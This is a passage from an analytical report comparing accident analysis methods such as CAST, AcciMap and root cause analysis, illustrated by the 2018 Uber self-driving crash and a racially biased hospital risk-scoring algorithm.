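Even a perfect version of this study would test hazard prediction, not accident analysis. Success with STPA gives some support to the idea it shares with CAST, that missing controls are worth looking for. It does not show that CAST would have explained the hydrogen fire better than a good root cause analysis.

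### The developers' part in the evidence

None of the four studies was independent of the people who developed the methods. Leveson supervised both ship theses, and her colleague John Thomas was the lead author of the nuclear study and a co-author of the fertilizer paper. The nuclear study's other authors worked with him on behalf of the regulator, so it was not solely a developer's assessment of his own method.

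The same is true of most comparisons on MIT's publication list. Its compilers have labelled 16 works as comparisons. Eight are MIT theses, seven were written or co-written by Leveson or Thomas, and the last is a thesis from Lund University in Sweden. All three labelled with both CAST and root cause analysis are MIT master's theses. MIT's list naturally contains a lot of MIT's work, so these figures don't describe all research, but they show that a manager who goes to the main source for these methods will find very little evidence from outsiders.

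Developers know how to use their method properly, and a trial with badly trained analysts would be unfair to the newer method. Leveson complains that many published comparisons put expert HAZOP teams against people who are new to STPA. But a developer may also, without being dishonest, choose cases that suit the method, help analysts when they get stuck, and decide which differences count as important findings. It would be better if developers trained the analysts and somebody else chose the accidents and judged the results.

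People outside the group have asked for such evidence for years. In 2014 VTT, the Finnish technical research centre, compared methods for nuclear control systems. It reported that in some systems STPA had found faults that older methods had missed, but it wanted more independent experience with STPA. In April 2026 Leveson herself wrote that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP existed and that evaluation in the process industry was only beginning. The independent studies of Grayrigg and the *Sewol* mainly compare systems methods with each other rather than with established methods.

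### Cost and slow adoption

Whether the new methods take more work depends on what they replace. In the fertilizer study, the STPA team had less than half the members and less than half the time of the HAZOP team. If "time" means hours spent in meetings, STPA used less than a quarter of the person-hours. But HAZOP is labor-intensive, since it occupies a large group of specialists. At Grayrigg, STAMP took about twice as long as the lighter methods.

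Leveson says that comparisons in other industries have found STPA cheaper than standard techniques, particularly once people have training and experience. She does not cite the comparisons there, and she agrees that researchers still need to compare its costs with those of HAZOP. Her claim is also about STPA rather than CAST. A company that does a simple root cause analysis in a few days is unlikely to save money by interviewing 22 people for a CAST report, as the MIT team did at the American hospital. Any benefit would have to come from better recommendations.

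Training is a more predictable expense. The nuclear project suggests that an organization needs an experienced instructor, several sessions and realistic practice, and that busy employees will miss some of the training unless managers set aside time for it. One NRC participant thought that senior managers and rulemaking staff might first have to accept that, compared with existing plant practice, the gain in safety justified the cost. That is hard to judge from the available studies because none estimates the value of avoiding an accident.

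Official guidance on investigation has been slow to change. A US Department of Energy standard on causal analysis (DOE, 2024) covers four commonly used methods in detail: barrier analysis, change analysis, events and causal factors charts, and the anatomy of an event model. CAST is not among them. This is only one department, but it is responsible for nuclear sites and so has more reason than most to be interested in accident analysis.

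The DOE standard also shows why changing methods is awkward. It includes a tree of numbered causes, and the 2024 edition retired seven codes for skill-based errors and defined seven new ones. An organization that codes every incident this way can count causes and look for trends. CAST produces a long explanation of one accident, which is hard to add to a database. A safety department that reports such counts to its managers every quarter has to keep the old system, run both systems, or give up comparisons with earlier years.

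Underwood and Waterson's advice after Grayrigg to reserve STAMP for researchers points to another obstacle. An investigator has to finish a report, explain it to people unfamiliar with control structures, and move on to the next accident, while a doctoral student can spend a year on one derailment. This helps explain why universities have produced so many CAST analyses. Slow adoption does not show that practitioners have tested the method and found it inadequate.

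### Measuring later accidents

None of the four studies measured whether an organization had fewer accidents after changing its method. According to MIT's summary of *Safety-III*, industries, particularly aviation, have used a holistic approach based on systems theory to reduce accident rates significantly. But airlines also got better aircraft, training and navigation equipment over the same decades, and official investigators have rarely used CAST, so aviation's falling accident rates are weak evidence for CAST.

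A proper trial would randomly assign organizations to CAST or to well-run root cause analysis. It would have to randomize whole hospitals or plants, because a recommendation from one investigation can affect everyone who works there. Both groups would need the same training time, investigators' hours, access to managers and money to carry out recommendations. The people counting later accidents would have to be unaware of which method each site used. They would preferably count from medical records or physical evidence, because a hospital that gets better at investigation may also report more of its mistakes.

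The number of accidents required is a serious obstacle. The table gives rough calculations for a trial with two equal groups, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, and the usual 5 percent significance level. The calculations assume that accidents happen independently and that sites have similar underlying rates. The illustrative rates are five relevant accidents a year at each hospital and one major explosion per 1,000 years of operation at each chemical plant.

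| True reduction in accidents | Accidents needed in the comparison group | Hospitals per group in a two-year trial | Plants per group in a ten-year trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49 | 5 | 4,900 |
| 30% | 150 | 15 | 15,000 |
| 20% | 355 | 36 | 35,500 |

A trial in hospitals looks possible, although differences between hospitals would raise these numbers, and five per group would be too few in practice. Major explosions are too rare for a trial, so researchers would have to count something more common, such as leaks or unplanned shutdowns. But at Moerdijk the number of leaks was falling before the explosion and so gave no warning of it.

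The hospital figures also assume that the method affects all the accidents being counted. If investigations can influence only a tenth of them and CAST halves that tenth, the total falls by 5 percent, and the comparison group would need about 6,100 accidents. A sensible trial would therefore focus on a few kinds of accident that the investigations had specifically tried to prevent, chosen before anyone saw the results.

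A cheaper test would adapt the fertilizer study to accident analysis. Many disasters follow a smaller incident with similar causes, as the explosion at Moerdijk followed the runaway at Nanhai. Researchers could collect the evidence on such incidents, remove identifying details, and give it to teams who did not know what had happened next. They would randomly assign each team to use CAST or root cause analysis and give all teams equal time. Independent engineers would then judge whether each team's recommendations would have prevented the later accident.

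The files should include incidents that were not followed by a disaster, so that a team could not do well by recommending changes to everything. The test would not show whether a company would have accepted the recommendations, and a judgment that they would have prevented an accident is weaker evidence than a real fall in accidents. But the test could use accidents that have already happened, and both methods would start with the same chance of finding what the original investigators missed.

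## The 2018 Uber crash and whether analysts agree

One group of researchers gave thirty people the same evidence about an accident and the same amount of time to analyze it, then measured how closely their analyses matched. The accident was the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, the first in which a self-driving test vehicle killed a pedestrian. It is also a good case for comparing a driver-error account with a systemic one, because the safety driver was in fact watching television.

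### The last six seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 45 mph when a woman began pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The vehicle hit her at 39 mph and she died at the scene. The operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was unhurt. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline from the vehicle's records, condensed here.

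| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other", and the software predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | The classification changes to "bicycle", with the same two predictions |
| 1.5 | The classification returns to "other", partly in the SUV's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
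| 1.2 | The software recognizes a bicycle in its path and an emergency, and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the software begins a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |

Every time the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded its record of where the object had been. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object. The software could predict that someone would cross the road if it had consistently recognized them as a pedestrian, but Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk.

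Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the vehicle brake violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but the software did not alert her. When the second ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within Uber's limit on braking, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

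Volvo's own emergency braking was off. Uber disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing one set of commands over the other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British organization, also found on a test track that a standard model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

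The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the vehicle was moving on public roads, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact.

### What "driver error" leaves out

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and inadequate safety culture as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's impaired crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. As at Birmingham, the NTSB addressed its recommendations to parties not named in the probable cause. Two of the six went to the National Highway Traffic Safety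 Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to the association of state motor vehicle administrators, and one to Uber.

Calling one party's failure the probable cause and another's a contributing factor can suggest that the first party is guilty and the second merely careless. Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 1*, notes that prosecutors charged the operator while Uber escaped liability. Another article on his website, Visual Expert, calls the NTSB's conclusions surprising because the agency accepted the evidence that people become less vigilant when they monitor automation, yet named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause.

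The NTSB's statement is still true, though incomplete. The operator broke a rule she had been taught, and she could probably have prevented the death by following it. But a company that accepted only this explanation would replace her without changing the job.

The job itself made inattention likely. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. According to research the NTSB reviewed, people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so each uneventful trip made the next one harder to supervise. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had also put two people in each vehicle, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. It then gave both tasks to the operator and replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet, which allowed it to run more vehicles. This removed a second person who might have seen a hazard or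 objected to the operator watching a television show.

Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even these few checks found 18 operators who had broken the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. She had no disciplinary record and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. In CAST's terms, Uber's managers had a feedback channel but hardly used it, so nothing corrected their belief that she was watching the road.

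The two main safeguards, the operator and the software, also relied on each other. Uber needed attentive operators because the software was experimental, and it let the software delay braking because an operator was supposed to be attentive. Trainers used motorized dummies to teach operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, but the software's designers had not included crossing there among a pedestrian's likely goals. An explanation of the crash that considers only the operator's phone use does not account for these decisions.

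### An AcciMap made before the final report

In 2019, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues were choosing a method for a possible British road accident investigation body. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, they analysed the crash with eight methods, including fault trees, HFACS, AcciMap and CAST. The full investigation was still going on, so they worked from the NTSB's short preliminary report and news stories.

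Their AcciMap started with an Actor Map, a diagram of everyone who shared responsibility for safety. It had 19 actors on eight levels: Rasmussen's six, slightly modified, plus national committees and international influences. They then asked what each actor had done or failed to do, and found 39 decisions, actions and events. The lack of standards for testing automated vehicles appeared near the top of the map. As background, they described how California regulators revoked the registrations of Uber's vehicles because the company would not get permits, and how Arizona's governor then encouraged it to test in his state.

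Stanton's conference paper about the same crash, *Actor Map and AcciMap*, describes the wider influences as "necessary for the collision to occur". The evidence for this strong claim is weaker for influences further from the vehicle. The table below uses facts from the NTSB's final report, and the judgments in the last column are illustrative.

| Level | Factor | Would changing it have prevented the death? |
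|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Software discarded tracking history and did not expect jaywalkers | Very likely, since Uber's later software braked in time in a simulation |
| Vehicle | Volvo's emergency braking was off | Likely, according to simulations and track tests |
| Safety driver | Operator watched her phone | Likely, since she would have had two to four seconds |
| Company | Uber removed the second operator | Plausibly, if that person had been watching the road or discouraged the phone |
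| Company | Supervisors rarely reviewed recordings | Plausibly, since regular checks could have found her phone use |
| State | Arizona did not review companies' safety plans before testing | Perhaps, if reviewers had asked about inattentive operators |
| Federal | Safety self-assessments were voluntary, and NHTSA did not approve them | Perhaps, if NHTSA had required and properly evaluated them |

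Nobody can simulate how an Arizona permit office would have acted. The higher levels of an AcciMap still matter for prevention, because a state that reviews every application might catch the next company's mistake, while a repair to Uber's software helps only Uber. But every box in an AcciMap looks equally certain, so a reader cannot tell that engineers have tested one factor on a track while another depends on what a hypothetical official would have asked.

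Some of the boxes were also wrong. Stanton and colleagues wrote that the road had no lighting and recommended that city planners improve it. The NTSB found that streetlights lit the woman's path well enough for a driver to see her. The researchers also thought that Uber's engineers had disabled Volvo's braking to avoid an erratic ride. The engineers had disabled it because of the radar and brake conflicts, though a similar concern about the ride was the reason for the one-second delay in Uber's own software. The recommendation to leave the Volvo system intact was right, but because of those conflicts, Uber could follow it only after changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority.

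The CAST analysis had a similar problem. The researchers concluded that the failures mostly involved control rather than feedback. The final report makes this hard to accept, given the unwatched recordings, the missing alert and the software that discarded the record of where the woman had been. The researchers could not have known about the recordings or the discarded record in 2018. As with the Cessna that crashed near Cape Town, good evidence about a company's decisions seems to have mattered more than the choice of method.

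They drew up 21 recommendations. Ten were for various bodies to write or enforce standards, laws and permits, and several of these repeat the same idea at different levels. The practical recommendations were to put two people in each vehicle, analyze the driver's task properly, and require permits for testing, and these hold up well. Uber returned to two operators before it resumed testing in December 2018, and it added a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB later asked Arizona to require applications that include a plan for managing inattentive operators.

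Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap for British road investigations after rating eight methods themselves. One set of criteria came from Rasmussen, who invented AcciMap, and they admit it is perhaps no surprise that AcciMap did well on those. They also worried that analysts without a standard list of factor types might get different results, and found that hardly anyone had measured the reliability of most of these methods.

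### The experiment

Three of those researchers then helped to measure it in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2024). The data came from workshops held in Queensland, Australia, in October and November 2020 for people who worked in safety or human factors. Participants analysed the Uber crash with AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, then repeated the analyses four weeks later. Of the 43 people who came to the first workshop, 30 completed both with usable data.

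Salmon and colleagues introduced AcciNet (Accident Network) in 2020 to show how failures interact with normal performance. An analyst starts with a network of the tasks that people and machines have to do, attaches each contributory factor to a task, and classifies what went wrong with that task.

Participants had training and a 30-minute group practice with each method, using the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, and then worked alone for an hour under exam conditions. They received a presentation and a written description of the Uber crash. They also received most of the analysis:

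- **AcciMap:** a list of 37 factors, to place on eight levels and connect with links.
- **CAST:** a finished control structure with 14 control and feedback mechanisms, and 17 factors to assign to them and classify as types of control or feedback failure.
- **AcciNet:** a finished network of 19 tasks, and 35 factors to assign and classify.

Hulme and colleagues did this on purpose, to separate the effect of the methods from people's skill at reading accident reports. They compared each of the 30 participants' work with that person's own earlier work. To measure agreement between people, they compared the second-workshop results of ten of the more experienced participants.

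### Counting agreement

The scoring comes from signal detection theory, which researchers also use to study medical tests and radar. One person's analysis serves as a prediction of another's. Suppose we use analyst A to predict analyst B:

- A **hit** (H) is a choice that both made.
- A **miss** (M) is a choice that B made and A did not.
- A **false alarm** (F) is a choice that A made and B did not.
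- A **correct rejection** (C) is an option that neither chose.

Here the words indicate only whether the two agree, not whether B is right, so a mistake that both make counts as a hit.

The hit rate is H/(H + M), the share of B's choices that A also made. The false alarm rate is F/(F + C). Neither uses all four counts, so the researchers combined them in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

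MCC = (H × C − F × M) / √[(H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M)]

It is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 when one analysis does not help predict the other, and −1 when the two are exact opposites.

If two analysts, A and B, each place the 37 factors on the eight levels and agree about 21 of them, there are 21 hits. Each of the other 16 factors produces a false alarm, because A chose a level that B did not, and a miss, because A did not choose B's level. A correct rejection is a level that neither analyst chose for a factor. There are seven of these for each factor they agree about (21 × 7 = 147) and six for each factor they disagree about (16 × 6 = 96), for a total of 243.

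| | B chose this level | B did not |
|---|---|---|
| **A chose this level** | 21 hits | 16 false alarms |
| **A did not** | 16 misses | 243 correct rejections |

The top of the formula is 21 × 243 − 16 × 16 = 4,847. The bottom is √(37 × 37 × 259 × 259) = 9,583. The MCC is therefore about 0.51.

The hit rate is 21/37, or 0.57. The false alarm rate is 16/259, or 0.06, which is low only because there are so many wrong levels to reject. The MCC is easier to interpret here. Two people who placed factors at random would agree on about one in eight, or between four and five of the 37, and would have an MCC of about 0. Our pair is roughly halfway between that and complete agreement.

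### How far the analysts agreed

The example is close to typical, since the median hit rate between analysts placing AcciMap factors was also 0.57. The table gives the main figures, using means for results for the same person and medians for results between people.

| | AcciMap | CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same person, four weeks apart** | | | |
| Hit rate for placing factors | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
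| Hit rate for linking or classifying them | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Overall MCC | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| **Different people** | | | |
| Hit rate for placing factors | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Hit rate for linking or classifying them | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Overall MCC | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

Hulme and colleagues wanted hit rates above 0.8, and none of the methods came close. Analysts did not reproduce their own results very well either. When they drew AcciMap links a second time, with the same accident, factors and instructions, 26 of the 30 had a hit rate below 0.6.

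Agreement between analysts was clearly higher with CAST. The researchers therefore suggest that practitioners consider CAST, especially those who work alone or in small teams. The *Sewol* comparison supports the same conclusion.

AcciMap and CAST scored almost equally on placing factors, at 0.57 and 0.61. Nearly all of CAST's advantage comes from the other task, which differed between the two methods. AcciMap users had to decide which of 37 factors had caused which others, while CAST users had to choose a category for each of 17 factors from a fairly short list and did not have to draw any causal links. I think the experiment therefore shows that people agree more about categories than about causes, but not quite that CAST is the more reliable way to explain an accident.

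AcciMap's low score for links is still a serious problem, because the links are the reason for drawing a map instead of writing a list, as at Zeebrugge. With a hit rate of 0.27, a typical analyst reproduced only about a quarter of another's links, even with every factor supplied. A company that orders one AcciMap from one analyst can rely on its factors much more than on its links.

The statistical tests probably also make the difference between methods look more certain than it is. The researchers made 90 comparisons for each method, but from only ten people, comparing each of the 45 possible pairs in both directions. Each person appears in 18 of these comparisons, so one eccentric analyst could affect a fifth of the data. The gap between 0.49 and 0.31 is large enough that I would still expect CAST to come out ahead if the experiment were repeated, but with less confidence than a *p*-value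 below 0.001 suggests.

With CAST, people agreed with others about as well as they agreed with themselves. For classifying factors, the hit rate was higher between people (0.56) than for the same person over time (0.43), the reverse of what you would normally expect. This is probably because the comparison between people used ten experienced participants who had just had their second round of training, while the comparison over time included everyone's first attempt. If so, people were still learning CAST during the study, and more training might raise its reliability further.

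The 30 participants are described in the abstract as "expert analysts", but only two reported medium or high expertise in CAST, eight in AcciMap and none in AcciNet. They were experienced safety professionals using unfamiliar methods, much like the staff of an organization that has just decided to adopt one.

### The work the participants were spared

An analyst studying a real accident has to find the factors and may invent some, as the Scottish hospital teams did. In the Uber experiment the list of factors was fixed, so nobody could invent one or repeat the mistake about the streetlights by relying on a bad source.

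The CAST participants had to do even less of the work themselves, because they did not have to draw the control structure. This is one of the hardest parts of the method, and in the cortisol case it revealed a lack of communication from the oncologist and surgeon. Two people analysing the Uber crash might easily draw different structures. One might include Volvo, which let Uber switch off its braking system, and another might start with Uber, so they would ask different questions.

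Hulme and colleagues say that reliability would have been lower if participants had built their own control structures and task networks, or used the methods to investigate. The MCC of 0.49 for CAST is therefore best read as a rough upper limit for newly trained people working alone. It does not show whether CAST would still be more reliable than AcciMap if people had to do the whole analysis. CAST users might disagree so much about the control structure that the difference disappeared, or the structure might keep them focused on the same organizations while AcciMap users focused on many different ones.

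The experiment also left out the part of CAST that its supporters value most, because participants did not have to explain why removing the second operator had made sense to Uber's managers, or write recommendations. They only identified where a control had failed and classified the failure, so two analysts could classify the decision to remove the operator identically and still disagree about what to do next.

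### Whether they were right

Analysts who agree may share the same mistake. In a companion study, *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (2021), Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared practitioners' results with an expert analysis, using the same training and scoring. The correlation was weak to moderate for all three methods. The researchers concluded that the methods had not achieved satisfactory validity and that more research was needed before people could use them with confidence.

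The three methods did about equally well when compared with the experts, although CAST users later agreed more with one another. This fits the possibility that some of CAST's extra agreement comes from its structure and does not bring people closer to the right answer.

However, the study's measure of validity depends on the experts being right. Stanton and Salmon are experts, and their 2019 analysis got the lighting wrong. Some questions, such as which level a factor belongs on, may not have a right answer. Arizona's decision not to require an application could go under government or under regulators, depending on whether the analyst focuses on the governor's order or the transportation department that carried it out. An analyst who disagrees with the expert about that has not misunderstood the crash. The low scores for links are more worrying, because whether one factor caused another is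 a question of fact.

### CAST's categories

The failure categories used with CAST have drawn criticism since the Mangatepopo comparison in 2012. Critics think they suit engineering better than social systems, and Hulme and colleagues say their results support the case for a more user-friendly set.

Stanton and colleagues' version of the classification has three main headings: inadequate enforcement of constraints, inadequate execution of a control action, and inadequate or missing feedback. The entries under them, such as "inadequate actuator operation", "inadequate sensor operation" and "time lag", work well for a thermostat but are hard to apply to the fact that Uber's supervisors seldom watched the recordings. The cameras were working, so the sensor was adequate, and the system's design did provide feedback. The failure could be a communication flaw, although nobody had tried to communicate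 anything. It could also be the lack of a rule requiring regular checks, which would belong under a different heading.

The categories also overlap. Communication flaws and time lags appear under both execution and feedback, and poor coordination between decision-makers appears under both enforcement and feedback. Two analysts who understood an event the same way could therefore choose different headings, and a scoring system like the one in the experiment would count this as a disagreement. Some of CAST's unreliability may come from these harmless differences in labeling.

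Leveson's supporters could reasonably reply that the categories are meant to help analysts find problems, and that analysts don't need to agree on how to label a problem once they have found it. This defence works for a single investigation, but not for counting failures across many accidents.

### Making the methods more consistent

Hulme and colleagues suggest that software could show AcciMap users their factors again and ask which are related, as an Australian reporting app for outdoor activities already does. They also suggest a standard list of factor types, which might help people notice common patterns, although Igene's small study found lower reliability with such a list. Hulme and colleagues mention that large language models might suggest links, but nobody had tested this when they wrote. Suggestions from one model would probably make analysts agree more whether or not the links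 were real, so a test would have to measure validity as well as agreement.

They also want to compare individuals with teams and to repeat the experiment with highly trained analysts. Both would make the results more relevant to official investigations, where several people usually work on a report and check one another's conclusions.

The problem also affects methods for predicting risks. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and their colleagues tested three of these methods, including STPA. Stability and accuracy were again weak to moderate, with no significant differences between the methods.

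Researchers could fairly easily prepare a harder version of the Uber experiment. They could give participants the NTSB's published factual reports on the vehicle, the recordings and Uber's operations, and ask them to find the factors and draw the control structure themselves. Because the crash is now so well known, many participants would remember the official conclusions, so a less famous accident with equally good documentation would be a better choice.

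## A biased hospital algorithm analysed with CAST

Few accidents involving AI get a federal investigation like the one after the Uber crash. Walsh and Schulker (2025), data scientists at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, used CAST on a case without one. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* analyses a commercial algorithm that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care. Nobody at the hospital had reported an accident, and outside researchers found the bias by comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' medical records.

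### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many American health systems run care management programs, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients likely to benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identifies the software as Impact Pro. Optum, which the insurer UnitedHealth owns, developed it.

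The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the program would help.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically identified group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

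The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its developers had trained it on insurance claims to predict each patient's costs in the following year, and it predicted them about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Obermeyer and colleagues found average costs of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including poor access to transport, competing demands from work and child care, distrust of the health system, and discrimination. Because the algorithm used cost to measure need, it underestimated Black patients' needs relative to white patients'. Like the computer at the English chemical plant, the software worked as its designers had specified.

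### What each controller did

Following the CAST steps, Walsh and Schulker identified the loss as death or injury and the hazard as a failure to enroll high-risk patients. Their control structure has four controllers above the patients. The table summarizes their findings.

| Controller | Responsibility | Part in the loss | Reasons given | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Distribute medical resources effectively | Approved a model that predicted an imperfect stand-in for need | They could not see how the model worked | How the model performed in use |
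| Engineers | Create a model for distributing those resources | Chose the stand-in | They knew little about the medical and social context and had no better measure | How the model performed in use |
| Algorithm | Assign patients with complex needs to the program | Did not assign some of them | It predicted future claims instead of future needs | None listed |
| Doctors | Assign patients with complex needs to the program | Did not assign some of them | Some assignments were automatic, and doctors trusted the model and showed a similar bias | How the model's decisions turned out |

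The last column is the most useful. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing scores with diagnoses and test results from the hospital's own patients, so the hospital could have done the same. Walsh and Schulker suggest tracking the number of active chronic conditions among enrolled patients, but someone would also have to break the figures down by race to reveal this bias. Rasmussen's remark about measuring channels applies here, because insurance claims measure the care people received, and nobody was checking that against how ill they were.

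The reasons are less well supported, because Walsh and Schulker report no interviews with the administrators or engineers, yet present these people's beliefs as findings. In her Moerdijk analysis, Leveson often wrote a question when she lacked such evidence. One of the reasons is also hard to accept. Walsh and Schulker write that the engineers had no better measure of medical need, but they later recommend predicting the number of active chronic conditions, which Optum calculated when it checked the study's results on its own data.

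*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the engineers as explicitly concerned about bias but unaware that their choice of cost hid it. If the engineers knew too little about unequal access to care, they needed advice from people who knew more, but if they were worried about bias and thought that leaving out race had dealt with it, they needed a test that could have shown they were wrong.

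The control structure also stops rather low, at the hospital's administrators. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. A developer who switched to predicting illness would probably have done worse on that test. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth about the algorithm only after the study appeared. An analyst who included the actuaries and the regulators could have asked why the whole industry measured success by cost, and why no regulator had checked what the scores meant for patients.

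### Whether a doctor in the loop would help

Walsh and Schulker consider the algorithm's authority a flaw in the control structure. They list other arrangements, such as giving doctors a recommendation or a list of risk factors, or using the software to audit doctors' decisions. But they warn that these would work only if doctors did not share the algorithm's bias. Optum maintained that doctors already had the final say, and told WIRED that its tools should never replace a doctor's expertise and knowledge of the patient.

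The enrollment figures support the warning, but they also suggest that the algorithm had less authority than Walsh and Schulker describe. Only 1.3 percent of the observations in the study were of enrolled patients, while the automatic threshold covered the top 3 percent of scores, so more than half of the patients above the threshold apparently never enrolled. Doctors' responses to the scores, along with administrative rules, largely determined who did. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the actual enrollment with other ways of filling the same number of places.

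| How patients are chosen | Black share of those enrolled | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrollment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted illness among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Highest predicted illness | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The enrolled patients had about as many chronic conditions as patients chosen at random from people with similar scores would have had. The share who were Black was slightly higher than random selection would have produced, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If the hospital was relying on doctors to notice patients who were sicker than their scores implied, that safeguard did very little.

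This doesn't quite show that doctors had a similar bias. Doctors may have trusted the score, been too busy to read the extra information, or considered needs that a count of illnesses leaves out. Some patients may have declined, and others were ineligible because of where they lived or which practice they attended. The remedy depends on the reason. Explaining what the score predicts would help a doctor who trusts it too much, but would do little for one who has ten minutes to review a list of names.

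Kroll and colleagues warn more broadly that relying on a human in the loop can shift responsibility for a bad design onto a worker who has neither the information nor the time to correct it, as happened to Uber's safety driver. Under Optum's account of how hospitals should use its scores, a doctor would be at fault for failing to notice that a score underestimated a patient's needs, even though the doctor and the administrators may not have known that the score predicted spending.

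### The four recommendations

Walsh and Schulker made four recommendations:

- **Broader review.** Include medical experts and diverse panels when designing and reviewing the algorithm.
- **A different target.** Train the model to predict something closer to health, such as the number of active chronic conditions.
- **Published results.** Collect and publish the algorithm's decisions, without identifying patients, so that doctors, administrators and patients can see trends among groups.
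- **A different division of work.** Explore other ways to combine doctors and software, such as having the model advise doctors or audit their decisions.

Changing the target has by far the best evidence. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0 percent when it predicted avoidable cost from emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7 percent when it predicted chronic conditions. Predicting chronic conditions is less useful to a hospital that wants to control spending, because the highest-risk group then accounted for only 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent when the model predicted total cost.

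The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on almost 3.7 million insured patients across the country. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

All of this was in the 2019 paper, so the most effective remedy did not come from CAST. CAST adds attention to how an organization would notice the next bad target. The recommendations on review and published results address this, but they don't specify who should look at the results or what gap should lead someone to act. Checking need not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 paper, describes a method that identified the bias in cost data from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3 percent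 of those available.

### A survey of 100 incidents

The case came from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms and near misses involving AI. Before analysing the case in detail, Walsh and Schulker surveyed 100 of the database's entries, concentrating on tangible harms and near misses. They found seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were death or injury and property damage. These mostly involved vehicles and other mobile systems, and often happened because a machine did not keep a minimum distance from something. Loss of freedom and loss of income or benefits were also common. These mainly involved software for social services, courts and workplaces, and often happened because an organization wrongly imposed a sanction or withheld a benefit.

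Walsh and Schulker concluded that neither the losses nor the hazards were specific to AI. Drivers hit pedestrians and officials wrongly refused benefits long before machine learning. The finding is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse existing safety methods, but it partly follows from the method, because losses and hazards in STAMP do not name the component responsible. A collision gets the same entry whether a neural network or a tired driver caused it. Engineers have to fix the unsafe control actions and the scenarios behind them, and Walsh and Schulker say that these, along with the solutions, may still be specific to AI.

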